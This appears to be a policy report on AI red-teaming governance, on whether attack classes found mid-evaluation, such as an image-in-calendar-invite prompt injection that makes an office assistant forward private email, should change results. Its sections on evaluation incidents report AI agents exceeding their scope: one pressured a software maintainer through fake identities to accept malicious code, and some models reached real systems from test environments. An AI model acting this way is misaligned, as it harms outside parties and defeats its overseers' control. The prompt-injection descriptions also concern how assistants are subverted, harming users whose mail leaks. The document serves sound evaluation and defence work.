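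The developer may also say that the attack is unrealistic. The Forum recommends testing a model with representative safeguards in place, and notes that simulated conditions can't perfectly match the real world. If the test copy of the assistant lacked an image filter that every customer will have, the 30% success rate could be badly misleading. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Ilona Cohen of the security company HackerOne argued that red-teaming is more effective the more closely it mimics real use.

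Most of these interests are reasons to limit further testing, and they are much weaker reasons to exclude a result the evaluator already has. The tester has already made the 100 calendar attempts, so excluding them saves no testing time and protects no secrets. The company still faces the cost of repairing the assistant and perhaps delaying its release, but the weakness causes that cost whether or not it was on the list. The realism objection is different because it challenges the finding itself. The company should be able to raise it in reply, and the evaluator can answer by repeating the attack on the product as customers will receive it.

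The Forum also concedes in its report that adversarial testing can reveal vulnerabilities that "prescribed testing based on a priori agreement might miss", and that the most dangerous attacks might come to light only after deployment. This is the main reason for looking beyond the plan, and an industry body has little incentive to exaggerate it.

### People who never agreed to the plan

The company and the evaluator can agree to ignore the calendar attack, but not on behalf of a user whose payslip goes to a stranger, or a colleague who emailed that user in confidence. Brundage and colleagues point out that the people most affected by these systems have little ability to examine or contest how developers build them. The harm may also be harder to undo than a delayed release, because nobody can make a stranger forget a private email. Users have some interest in a quick release, since a useful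 assistant saves them time, but it is hard to see how they gain if the company doesn't have to answer for a weakness it knows about.

The developer may also have helped decide what went on the list. Brundage and colleagues warn that commercial pressure can push a company's own safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or approve a system prematurely to meet a release date. Outside auditors face a milder version of this pressure if the company chooses and pays them, because they may worry that an unfavourable report will lose them the next contract, even when the fee doesn't depend on the result. The paper cites the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients.

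This evidence comes mostly from other industries, and some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could benefit from more demand for audits. But the risk exists even if the company acts in good faith. A company that suggests three attack classes will suggest ones it has thought about, and these are likely to be the ones it has defended against. If attack classes added late were then excluded, no attack the company had failed to think of could count against it.

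Brundage and colleagues would let auditors adjust the scope during an audit, because a narrow scope can let companies meet commitments "in form but not in substance". They also want auditors to use predefined criteria and to pre-register their protocols where possible. These recommendations are compatible if the criteria define what counts as a failure and the auditors remain free to decide where to look for one. The company is then still entitled to know the requirement in advance, but it cannot veto the auditors' methods.

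### When the result has legal force

A developer has a stronger claim to advance notice when the consequences are more formal. An evaluator who publishes a finding doesn't force anyone to act on it, and a buyer can turn down a product for almost any reason, including a newly discovered attack. But an authority that can fine a company or keep its product off the market should tell the company beforehand what it must do to avoid those penalties. Otherwise the company can't reliably comply, and an official who disliked it could keep adding attack classes until its product failed one, even if only by chance.

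Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The comparable laws in California and New York contain no such requirement, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Carahsoft, a technology supplier, puts the civil penalties under the Illinois law at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

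The audit checks whether the developer has met the Act's main duties, including writing, publishing and following its own safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, applies safeguards against them, and uses third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards. The Act counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the findings.

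These provisions give developers ample notice, since each developer writes the framework that its auditor will check. They don't list any attack classes or specify whether testers may add one during an evaluation, so much depends on the framework's wording. If a developer promised to test only against a fixed list, the auditor would have little basis for criticising a failure to go beyond it, whereas a promise to keep testing as new attacks appeared would make late discoveries part of the published standard. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can't quietly narrow its promise after a bad result.

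Under the EU's rules, providers have more direct notice that methods will change. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to carry out adversarial testing, using protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. A provider can't know which attacks that will include next year, but it knows that last year's list may not be enough. Because the provider has the duty to test, it makes the first decisions about scope. Comparing coverage by kind of risk, Brundage and colleagues judge that the accompanying code of practice fully covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour and information security.

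The Illinois law also covers what developers say in public. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that honestly called its safeguards effective before anyone had found a way round them could presumably rely on this exemption. It would find that much harder if it repeated the claim after reading the evaluator's report.

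## How existing testing schemes handle attacks found after planning

Where the law has no rule on late attack classes, existing testing schemes offer some models to copy, although few of their organisers had exactly this problem in mind. Useful points of comparison are what the organisers fix beforehand, who may change it, until when, and what happens to findings from outside the plan.

### Version numbers

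MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and academics that builds benchmarks, released a draft jailbreak benchmark, v0.5, in October 2025. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AILuminate Security*. The test for text models starts with 1,200 prompts on hazardous subjects such as violent crime. The testers send each prompt to the model as written, then send versions that use jailbreak techniques such as role play, and measure how far the share of safe responses drops. MLCommons reports that 35 of the 39 text models got a lower grade under attack.

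MLCommons versions its attacks along with the rest of the benchmark. Every release has a version number, a review, an approval and a log of changes. Anyone making a material change to the prompts, the judge or the scoring has to file a ticket, analyse the impact and verify the benchmark again. Outsiders can propose new jailbreak tactics, which enter under documented rules meant to keep results comparable. MLCommons can also make emergency updates if it has criteria for reversing them. It doesn't define an emergency in its change rules, or say there whether a grade earned under an old version lapses when a new one appears.

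Unless MLCommons declares an emergency, a newly discovered attack has to wait for the next version, and the wait can be long. MLCommons planned to release v1.0 in the first quarter of 2026 and to add new techniques regularly after that. In February, MLCommons (2026) published a system for classifying jailbreaks and stated clearly that it was not a benchmark release. In June, MLCommons still listed the v0.5 draft on its website. An attack class discovered in November 2025 could therefore have waited seven months without being added.

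The new classification could settle some arguments about which attacks are new. In v0.5 an attack could belong to several categories, but the 2026 system puts each attack in exactly one, based on how it manipulates the model. If an attack fits no existing category, then a category is missing. MLCommons intends to revise the categories periodically. None of this would help with the calendar attack, because the benchmark covers jailbreaks but not prompt injections.

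Numbering a benchmark's versions doesn't make their scores comparable. MLCommons wants v1.0 to have more kinds of attack, hidden prompts in place of public ones, and a more accurate judge than v0.5's, which has a false-safe rate of 17.1% and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7%. If a model's score fell between the two versions, any of these changes might be responsible. To find out whether the model had become less safe, evaluators would have to run its old and new releases under the same version of the benchmark.

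Goel and colleagues keep the attacks secret and don't name the papers they took them from, but they describe the attacks privately to the owners of the systems they tested. The owners can then repair those weaknesses, but a better score on a rerun may reflect only those repairs. Goel and colleagues advise organisations that use the benchmark to test again when the model or its use changes, or when new attack classes appear.

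The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) gives more general advice about versions in its July 2026 guidance on automated evaluations. The guidance excludes red-team testing, so it applies to the office assistant only by analogy. It recommends version numbers with three parts: the first for significant design changes, the second for additions or adjustments, and the third for bug fixes. By that convention, the evaluator might label the agreed test 1.0.0 and the test with the calendar attacks 1.1.0. A reader could easily overlook the difference between those labels, even though the addition raised the pooled success rate from 1% to 5.1%.

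NAAIMES also considers pre-registration best practice, which it defines as documenting, reviewing and approving experiments, and even draft reports of results, before starting to set up the model. Evaluators may still tune prompts and settings afterwards, but only on data they won't use for the final score. As a starting point, the guidance suggests using 70–80% of the test items for tuning and 20–30% for the final run. Evaluators should record each change, their reason for it and its effect on the results.

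Another rule in the guidance would transfer well to red-teaming. Evaluators should score every model by the same criteria, but they may tailor the prompts to each model if they want to see the best it can do. Red-teamers would likewise keep the success criterion *s* the same and let the attacks vary.

### New rounds of a competition

In Gray Swan's competitions, the organisers fix the scenarios and judging for each round, but participants choose their own attacks, so they can use a new method without an amendment. New scenarios have to wait for the next round. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) announced quarterly updates to the 2026 prompt injection benchmark, with new scenarios and the latest models, so the next round should come within three months if Gray Swan keeps to its plan.

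The announcement includes no procedure for changing a scenario during a round or for reporting harm that the scenarios don't cover. This could matter because only attacks that stayed hidden from the user counted. If an assistant forwarded private mail to a stranger and told its user, the attack would have failed by the competition's standard, even though the stranger had received the mail.

Gray Swan also controls who sees the attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI receive the full set. Developers receive the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), so they can train defences. Gray Swan holds back the rest to keep future tests useful. It publicly released the scenarios, the judging system, a small sample of the attack data, and 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL 235B that didn't work on any closed-weight model.

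### A bounty judged against the model's documentation

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report weaknesses, so its organisers have to decide which attacks qualify. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) ran one for its language model OLMo at DEF CON, a hacking conference, in August 2024. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) says that 495 people took part over two days, submitting 200 reports and winning $7,400 of the $10,000 on offer.

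The organisers judged each report on whether the problem was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model card, a document describing what the model was for and how it should behave. They had made the card's claims too ambitious to be true so that participants would have plenty to challenge. They didn't publish a list of attacks, and a report could use any method as long as it showed a gap between the card and the model's behaviour.

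The panel that judged the reports, made up of people from Ai2 and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, changed the rules twice on the first day. Many participants had sent in single prompts that produced a harmful reply. The panel at first rejected these, because a model that answers differently each time will sometimes fail, and one bad reply doesn't show a systematic flaw. It then set two payments, $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a demonstration of systematic failure. Participants responded with so many jailbreaks that by the end of the day the panel was paying only for those that met the $500 standard.

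The panel's initial refusals frustrated one participant, a security engineer, as did its later decision to disqualify single jailbreaks. But he kept the $50 payments he had already earned, learned to demonstrate systematic failures, and finished with $2,350. The panel's second change applied only to later submissions, which was fairer than cancelling payments for work people had done under the earlier rule.

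The panel also updated the model card after another participant, a policy researcher, noticed that it could be read as supporting legal advice. The researcher showed that OLMo readily gave such advice, sometimes with errors and fabrications. Ai2 had disclaimed legal advice in a separate document that participants hadn't seen. The updated card ruled out legal advice, which gave users a useful warning. But OLMo itself had not changed, and the same bad advice no longer contradicted its documentation.

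A company could respond to the calendar attack in the same way, by adding a sentence to its manual saying that the assistant is not secure against images in invitations. The warning would be accurate, and buyers who read it could take it into account, but it would not help someone who had never seen the manual and whose employer had already bought the assistant. An evaluation that uses the developer's documents as its standard therefore needs to keep the original version and judge the finding against it.

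The team had expected WildGuard, a separate model that worked alongside OLMo to screen for harmful requests and replies, to block anything it caught. While reading the reports, the panel also learned that the version at the event instead sent the request back to OLMo with an instruction to refuse, which OLMo didn't always follow. Some of the jailbreaks may therefore have depended on this set-up. A complete log of prompts and replies made such checks possible and also stopped participants from reporting only the failures.

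Under rules like these, the tester who found the calendar attack could easily have submitted it if the model card promised that strangers couldn't control the assistant. One success might have earned $50, and 30 successes in 100 attempts would have had a good chance of earning $500.

Other public exercises have set narrower limits. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 exercise in which 457 people attacked three models in three set scenarios, such as making a meal planner give harmful food advice. In another exercise that year, participants looked for failures in six categories based on a NIST framework. The organisers also asked them to assess how useful the categories were, which let participants report gaps in the plan. The paper gives no rule for an individual failure that fits none of the six categories.

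### Testing again, and reporting between tests

The previous schemes mostly concern a single test or a series of scheduled ones. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* discusses when evaluators should return to a system they have already tested, and lists three kinds of trigger:

- a model overtakes the previous best, during training or after release
- the developer changes the system significantly, for example by connecting it to web search
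- outsiders make a discovery that affects what the system can do, such as a new way round its safeguards.

The institute says "a more sophisticated approach" would test at these points, but it does not present this as a rule it follows. The list gives no threshold for how serious a new bypass must be and no deadline for the retest. In February 2026, UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. An evaluator who applied the third trigger would then have had to retest many models.

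The institute also describes three tiers of testing, which let evaluators respond to surprises within a single evaluation. The first tier uses quick automated tests that give results in one or two weeks. If the results are concerning or surprising, evaluators move to the second tier, which includes manual work and new attack strategies. The third tier, for the most serious cases, adds full expert red-teaming and can take several more weeks. The institute calls the tiers a work in progress.

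Deciding how much to test based on early results can bias a success rate, as optional stopping does. This bias matters less to UK AISI because it doesn't certify systems as safe. It considers the science too young for that, but eventually wants to define in advance which results would cross a threshold for dangerous capabilities. An evaluator following this approach would treat the calendar attack as a reason to examine the assistant more closely, without immediately adding the 30 successes to a total.

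Someone can also find a bypass when no test is under way. UK AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, a September 2025 post written with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), considers how far the methods companies use for ordinary software flaws would work for AI safeguards. Rowe notes in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that the advice covers both bounty and disclosure programmes and draws on UK AISI's experience judging a Gray Swan competition.

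Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises the two agencies' advice. Developers should define the scope clearly, so that participants know what success looks like, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They should also review their own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses they find before inviting the public to look for more. The agencies warn that sorting through reports can take a lot of work, and that a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. They leave some hard questions open, including how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where a company will use the model, and how to handle an attack that works on several developers' models.

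The NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*, which covers software in general, recommends that a disclosure policy include guidance on what is in and out of scope. Someone who finds a serious bypass just outside the scope still needs somewhere to report it, so a developer can accept reports of all attacks but pay only for those in scope.

Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a standard form that records the system, the time, a description of the flaw, how to reproduce it and which policies it violates. For flaws in a model's outputs, it also recommends reporting how often the bad output appears. The evaluator could fill in such a form for the calendar attack without changing the agreed results.

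Goel and colleagues recommend that AI testers follow the disclosure timetable common in computer security. Someone who finds a flaw tells the developer privately, allows it 30, 60 or 90 days to respond, and may then publish. Keeping the flaw private protects users while the developer fixes it, and the deadline discourages the developer from ignoring the report.

Many companies aren't ready to receive vulnerability reports. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% provided no channel for reports and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers still lack a safe and reliable way to tell developers about jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a research organisation that looks for such weaknesses,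 so he knows the problem first-hand but would also benefit from easier reporting.

### Security testing outside AI

Testers of ordinary computer systems have dealt with unexpected findings for much longer. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115), from 2008, tells the parties to agree on rules of engagement before a test. These rules define what the testers may do without further permission, such as which systems they may probe and which techniques they may use. Within those limits, testers can follow up on what they find, for example by looking for further weaknesses from a machine they have broken into. They report during the test as well as at the end. An unexpected weakness in week three would be routine, unless pursuing it would exceed the testers' permissions.

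Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products such as smart cards, fixes how strong an attacker the product must resist. The developer states its security claims in a document called a security target. An independent evaluator then searches for weaknesses, using public sources and its own analysis, and tries to exploit them. The standard has five levels of vulnerability analysis, and the higher levels require resistance to stronger attackers. The evaluator rates how strong an attacker each attack requires by giving it points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it needs.

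If an attack works within the agreed attacker strength, the product doesn't pass until the developer has dealt with the weakness, even if nobody foresaw that kind of attack. If the attack needs a stronger attacker, the evaluator records it in the technical report as a "residual vulnerability", and the product can still pass.

The calendar attack would probably score few points, since anyone with an email account can send an invitation, although the evaluator would also count the work of devising the images. An attack that relied on a leaked copy of the developer's standing instructions would score more, and might pass the threshold for a residual vulnerability, which the parties would have agreed on before either attack existed.

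TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's framework for testing banks and other financial institutions, allows even the scenarios to change. Testers attack an institution's live systems without most of its defenders knowing. Beforehand, specialists describe the criminals or hostile states the institution is likely to face, and the red team turns these descriptions into scenarios with targets called "flags". A small control team inside the institution supervises the test with managers from the public authority.

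The red team uses the scenarios as a guide and can depart from them. If the bank's defences stop the testers, they can look for another route, or the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a login, so that the test can continue. The parties can also revise the flags as the test develops. A TIBER-EU test ends with a report, a joint review by attackers and defenders, and a plan for repairs. It has no pass mark, so a change of scenario can't make a bank fail, which removes the main reason to forbid one.

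### The rules side by side

| Scheme | Fixed beforehand | Who may change it | Until when | Where an outside finding goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons | Prompts, attacks, judge and scoring | MLCommons, under its change rules | Before release, except in an emergency | A proposal for a later version |
| NAAIMES | Protocol and separate sets of test data | The evaluator, with a record | Before the final run | Red-team findings aren't covered |
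| Gray Swan | Scenarios and judging | The organisers | Not stated for a round in progress | Not stated |
| OLMo bounty | Model card and three criteria | The judging panel | During the event | The panel could revise the card |
| UK AISI | Areas of risk and tiers of testing | UK AISI | No deadline | Deeper testing or a retest |
| SP 800-115 | What testers may do | The parties, by agreement | During the test, before testers exceed their permissions | Reports during and after the test |
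| Common Criteria | Security claims and the attacker's strength | The developer, by revising its claims | Before certification | A failure, or a residual vulnerability |
| TIBER-EU | Functions to test, flags and scenarios | The parties, with the authority's test managers | During the test | The report and repair plan |

### Three patterns and their costs

These schemes combine three patterns. In the first, organisers freeze a version of the test and schedule updates, as MLCommons does. This pattern is best for ranking systems and tracking one system over time, because every system faces the same test until the next version.

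A fixed comparison can find serious problems even if it includes no new attack classes. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI reports testing four leading models under identical conditions. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up, but the testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Every weakness involved a known attack class with an existing defence, so a frozen list that included those classes could in principle have revealed them all.

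The main drawback is that, until the next version appears, a buyer who relies on the score will see a 1% success rate and no sign of the calendar attack. Shorter intervals between versions reduce this delay, but each update means new results can't be compared with old ones unless someone reruns the old systems. Longer intervals also give developers more time to prepare for a version's particular attacks.

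The second pattern, which Common Criteria follows, fixes the type of attacker but lets the evaluator choose the methods. It suits pass-or-fail decisions, because those should depend on whether the product resists its likely attackers. The developer knows the standard in advance, and the evaluator can still use an attack that nobody had thought of when the parties signed the agreement.

This pattern depends heavily on the evaluator's skill. A weak evaluator may pass a product that a better one would fail, and two evaluators can disagree about how many points an attack deserves. AI adds another difficulty, because an attack that took an expert a month to invent may take a beginner a minute to copy once someone publishes it. A product that resisted beginners in January may not in June, even if neither the product nor the standard has changed. A pass of this kind therefore needs something like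 UK AISI's third trigger, so that evaluators test again when a new method makes attacks easier.

In the third pattern, the evaluator completes a fixed core of tests and reports everything else through a separate channel. MLCommons does part of this by privately describing attacks to the owners of the systems it tested, but those attacks come from its core. An evaluator of the office assistant could follow the whole pattern by reporting 6 successes in 600 planned attempts and filing the calendar attack as a separate finding. This keeps the new attack from changing the planned measurement and gets it quickly to the people who can fix it.

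The core and the channel both take work. The panel at DEF CON compared judging each of its 200 reports to a small peer review, and a developer who accepts reports all year needs staff who can do the same. The larger problem is that a separate finding may have no consequences. If the developer puts the 1% in its sales brochure and the 30% in a private file, the buyer knows no more than under a frozen list, and the developer can put off the repair until someone publishes or uses the attack.

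## Conditions for admitting a late attack class

A channel for late findings still needs a rule about what happens to them. The evidence and the arguments about fairness suggest six conditions that a late attack class might have to meet:

1. The attack falls within the agreed threat model.
2. It reproduces on held-out tasks.
3. It could cause serious harm.
4. The testers have permission and a safe environment.
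5. The evaluator has recorded the reason and the date.
6. Someone other than the finder and the developer decides.

These six conditions are a proposal, and none of the schemes compared above uses all of them. Each gives the wrong answer in some cases, often because a condition that makes sense for changing a score would also keep a danger from being reported.

### The threat model

Requiring a late attack to fit the agreed threat model protects the developer's claim to advance notice. But if the same requirement had applied to disclosure, it would have suppressed an important finding in 2026. That July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing a new simulated network with an older one by having AI agents try to break into both. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent acted against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an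 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI was measuring how well the agents could attack a simulated network, not whether they would act against outsiders. A strict threat-model condition would have excluded all 19 actions that AISI catalogued. The institute still published them, after notifying GitHub, which hosted the project. The condition is useful for deciding whether a system has failed an agreed test, but it shouldn't be used to decide whether to report a danger.

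### Reproduction on held-out tasks

The AISI finding would also have failed a reproduction test. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and AISI couldn't say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere. It could hardly have repeated the experiment on real maintainers to find out. In September, AISI published a safer test using simulations, in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI would have been wrong to keep the July incident quiet until that test was ready.

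One successful attack can justify a warning, but it isn't enough to estimate a success rate. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) also cautions that it isn't clear how far a capability shown in one setting carries over to another.

A reproduction requirement can also admit a misleading result. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network in which AISI had planted no attack path. Two OpenAI models took control of the network's research section in every completed run. But a router fault, which AISI disclosed along with the result, let a model reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones, so it started from a better position than AISI intended. Repeating the test on the same network would give the model the same advantage. To rule out such faults, an evaluator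 has to repeat the attack in a separately built environment, as well as on new tasks.

### Serious harm

A seriousness condition prevents trivial findings from reopening an evaluation, but testers can misjudge how serious a weakness is. In 2025, CAISI, the US testing centre, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says CAISI found two security flaws and at first thought the product's other defences made them useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combination worked about half the time, and could have let an attacker control the systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. A rule that admitted only findings with an obvious serious harm would have excluded both flaws.

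The condition can also admit attacks that give the attacker no new power. For example, someone who has stolen the user's email password might make the office assistant forward the whole mailbox. The harm would be serious, but the thief could already read the mail without the assistant.

### Why permission needs its own check

The other conditions cover a finding's quality, its importance and who handles it. Meeting them does not entitle a tester to interact with a third party's computer, and neither the company nor the evaluator can consent on the third party's behalf. Someone therefore has to check permission separately.

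AISI's July tests show how permissions set for earlier models can become unsafe with newer ones. The institute had left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' misuse filters. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models hadn't clearly needed that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that agents could complete the task only by going beyond its scope. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

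Written permissions also fail if the test environment doesn't match them. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Anthropic reviewed the records of over 141,000 cybersecurity tests and found three in which its models had reached real systems from environments run by outside testers. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic attributed the incidents to misconfigured environments. In a separate OpenAI evaluation run by Irregular, the model's instructions said it had no internet access, but it did. The fictional target shared its name with a real website, and the model broke into that site.

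A late attack class carries extra risk because the parties checked the environment with other attacks in mind. The office assistant's test accounts may be safe for attacks through emails and web pages. But a calendar invitation can trigger replies and reminders to everyone on its guest list, so a real address left on one invitation could send test messages outside the company.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that it has since tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed the design of the evaluations and their environments. In August, AISI had said that staff would have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. It had also said that monitoring would be able to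 flag or block actions outside the scope, and that extra checks would confirm that agents could solve each task by the intended route. AISI resumed most of its evaluations after completing the first phase of the work.

ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* says Anthropic will require outside testers to cut off internet access, monitor tests continuously and check whether tasks are impossible. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope with outside testers and how it assesses their requests for internet access or weaker safeguards.

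On 16 October, three US agencies published voluntary practices for testing highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports two that would apply naturally to late additions. Senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk before an evaluation starts or resumes, and organisations should use AI systems as red-teamers only where a system that strayed outside the scope couldn't harm critical systems. If the parties treated every new attack class as a restart, they would have to repeat both checks.

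The permission condition causes problems when the parties apply it to findings that already exist. The agents in these incidents acted without permission, so a rule against using unauthorised results would have suppressed reports of the incidents. Lack of permission is a reason to stop testing and deal with the breach. It is also a reason to exclude the result from a score, because testers shouldn't gain from exceeding their authority, but it doesn't justify hiding a danger that the result reveals.

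### A recorded reason and date

A record lets readers see what the evaluator knew when adding the class, but an accurate record can still describe a bad decision. If an evaluator writes, "14 May: added images in calendar invitations because the assistant fails on them," the addition is biased even though the date and reason are accurate.

A strict records condition would also exclude many findings. Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 published AI evaluation results. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published record lacked at least one basic detail that another evaluator would need to repeat the test. The missing details were mostly ordinary test settings, not reasons for late changes, but the figure suggests that few findings would meet a requirement for complete records. The company should still repair the assistant even if the calendar tester forgot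 to record the time of the first success.

The record should cover the test environment as well as the attack. SC Media's commentary raises the question of whether an evaluator who discovers a configuration error three months later could tell a customer which runs were affected. An evaluator who can't may have to withdraw every result, including those the error didn't affect.

### An independent decision

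The tester who found the attack may want recognition for it, and the developer wants to release its product, so neither should decide alone whether the attack counts. An outsider may not be independent either, especially if they hope for more work from the tester or the developer.

Gekker and colleagues show one way to handle such interests. Irregular had a stake in their recommendations, so RAND, the research organisation where some of them work, sent the paper to reviewers with no financial interest in the organisations affected. The reviewers received the full disclosure statement, and RAND asked them whether the method could have favoured people with a stake in the outcome. A reviewer of a late attack could receive the same kind of information about the tester and the developer.

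A government institute can also depend on developers. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* covered reports in September 2026 that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. Anthropic had already declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI before the model's release. In October, Britain's AI minister confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. AISI's access rests on voluntary agreements, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that it doesn't seek to mandate requirements. An institute that relies on voluntary access can give an independent opinion, but it may hesitate to do so if it would lose access to the next model as a result.

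Waiting for an independent decision can also hold back a finding that people need immediately. If the chosen reviewer is away for a week, the tester should still tell the company about the calendar attack that afternoon.

### How the reason needed changes with time

Before testing begins, nobody knows whether a new attack class will help or hurt a particular system. The evaluator can therefore add one for almost any relevant reason, including a tester's hunch, as long as the parties agree, the permissions cover it and every system in the comparison will face it.

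Once testing has started, the evaluator needs a reason for adding an attack class that doesn't come from the system's results. Suppose a security firm publishes an attack on calendar images in week two, before anyone has tried it on the office assistant. The evaluator could propose an amendment, agree on the number of attempts and the pass mark with the company, and add the class to the rival's evaluation as well. The tester's discovery in week three doesn't meet this standard, because the assistant's failure prompted the addition.

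Once the results are known, both sides can see whether adding an attack class would raise or lower the score. So the only good reason to change the score is an error in the test, such as a judge that misread replies or a fault in a simulated network. A new danger doesn't show that the old measurement was wrong. The 6 successes in 600 attempts remain a correct count, even if everyone now wishes the plan had included invitations.

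After release, buyers have relied on the score, so correcting an error also means telling them about the correction. A newly discovered attack should get its own dated result. For example, CAISI found an attack on ChatGPT Agent by testing the released product. The attack revealed a danger but did not make OpenAI's earlier tests inaccurate.

| When the attack turns up | Reason needed to report the danger | Reason needed to change the score |
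|---|---|---|
| Before testing | Credible evidence that the attack works | Any relevant reason |
| During testing | The same | A reason independent of the system's results, and an agreed amendment |
| After the results are known | The same | An error in the test |
| After release | The same | An error in the test, with a correction sent to those who relied on the score |

The standard for reporting stays the same because the date doesn't affect whether a stranger can make the assistant pass on private mail. Failing to report an attack is also more harmful after release, when real users are exposed. The evaluator may have to delay publishing the details so that attackers can't copy them, but has no reason to delay telling the developer.

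### Deciding what to do about the calendar attack

The tester now stops changing the images. The evaluator writes down the cases, the judge and the number of attempts, and checks that every invitation will stay inside the company's test accounts. The company agrees to the repeat, but not to a fourth class with its own pass mark. The attack makes the assistant forward private mail in 27 of 100 held-out cases. If the cases are roughly independent, the true success rate is probably between 19% and 36%. A reviewer whom both sides named before the test must settle any disagreement.

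The evaluator should disclose the attack. The company heard about it in week three, as soon as the tester had repeated the first success. The final report should describe the route, the harm and the 27 successes in 100, but keep the images private until the company has repaired the assistant or the disclosure deadline has passed. A channel for reporting agents that misbehave on their own might not accept this attack, because the US agencies' practices define a "control incident" by an agent's uninstructed actions. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices treat actions caused by a prompt injection as instructed. The evaluator should file an ordinary security report instead.

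Whoever controls the release should delay it. An attacker needs only the user's address, the attack works about a quarter of the time, and nobody can recall a private email once a stranger has it. The delay might be short if the company can stop the assistant from reading images in invitations. The testers should then attack the repaired version with new images, since the fix may block only the old ones. The company should be told that the release is delayed because of the newly discovered risk, not because the assistant failed the agreed test.

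Whether to let the pass stand is the hardest decision. If the attack counts as part of the email class, the assistant fails, because 27 successes far exceed the limit of 4. But the plan doesn't say whether an invitation is an email, and the company never had a chance to negotiate a mark for images. The reviewer should resolve that doubt in the company's favour and let the pass stand, since the delay already protects users. Wherever the company advertises the pass, it must print the calendar result beside it.

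If the plan defined its scope by the attacker and covered anything a stranger could send, the decision would change and the assistant would fail, even with the same 2% limit for each route.

The attack shouldn't enter the ranking yet. The published comparison remains 1% for the assistant and 2% for the rival on the three planned classes. An accompanying note says that the assistant also failed on calendar images and that nobody has tested the rival on them. A buyer who cares about calendars can use the note without mistaking it for a comparison.

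The evaluator must retest the rival before publishing any ranking that includes calendar attacks. The rival should face the same 100 cases, and its testers should get as much time to adapt the attack as the calendar tester had, to keep the comparison fair. The retest needs the rival company's permission. If the company refuses, the evaluator can still warn it about the weakness and leave the class out of the ranking.

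The next version of the test should include calendar invitations as an attack route, with fresh images, a pass mark agreed in advance and the same effort for every product. Until then, each company has a fair chance to prepare for that route without seeing the exact attacks.

### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose the attack works only if the invitation comes from a colleague's account, so the attacker first needs stolen credentials. The evaluator should still report it, but this attacker is stronger than the stranger in the agreed threat model. The pass would stand even under the plan written around the attacker, and the reviewer no longer has to interpret the word "email" to keep it. Release could probably go ahead while the company works on a fix, unless such accounts are easy to steal. The parties should add the attack to the next version only if they decide to test against attackers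 who already have a colleague's account.

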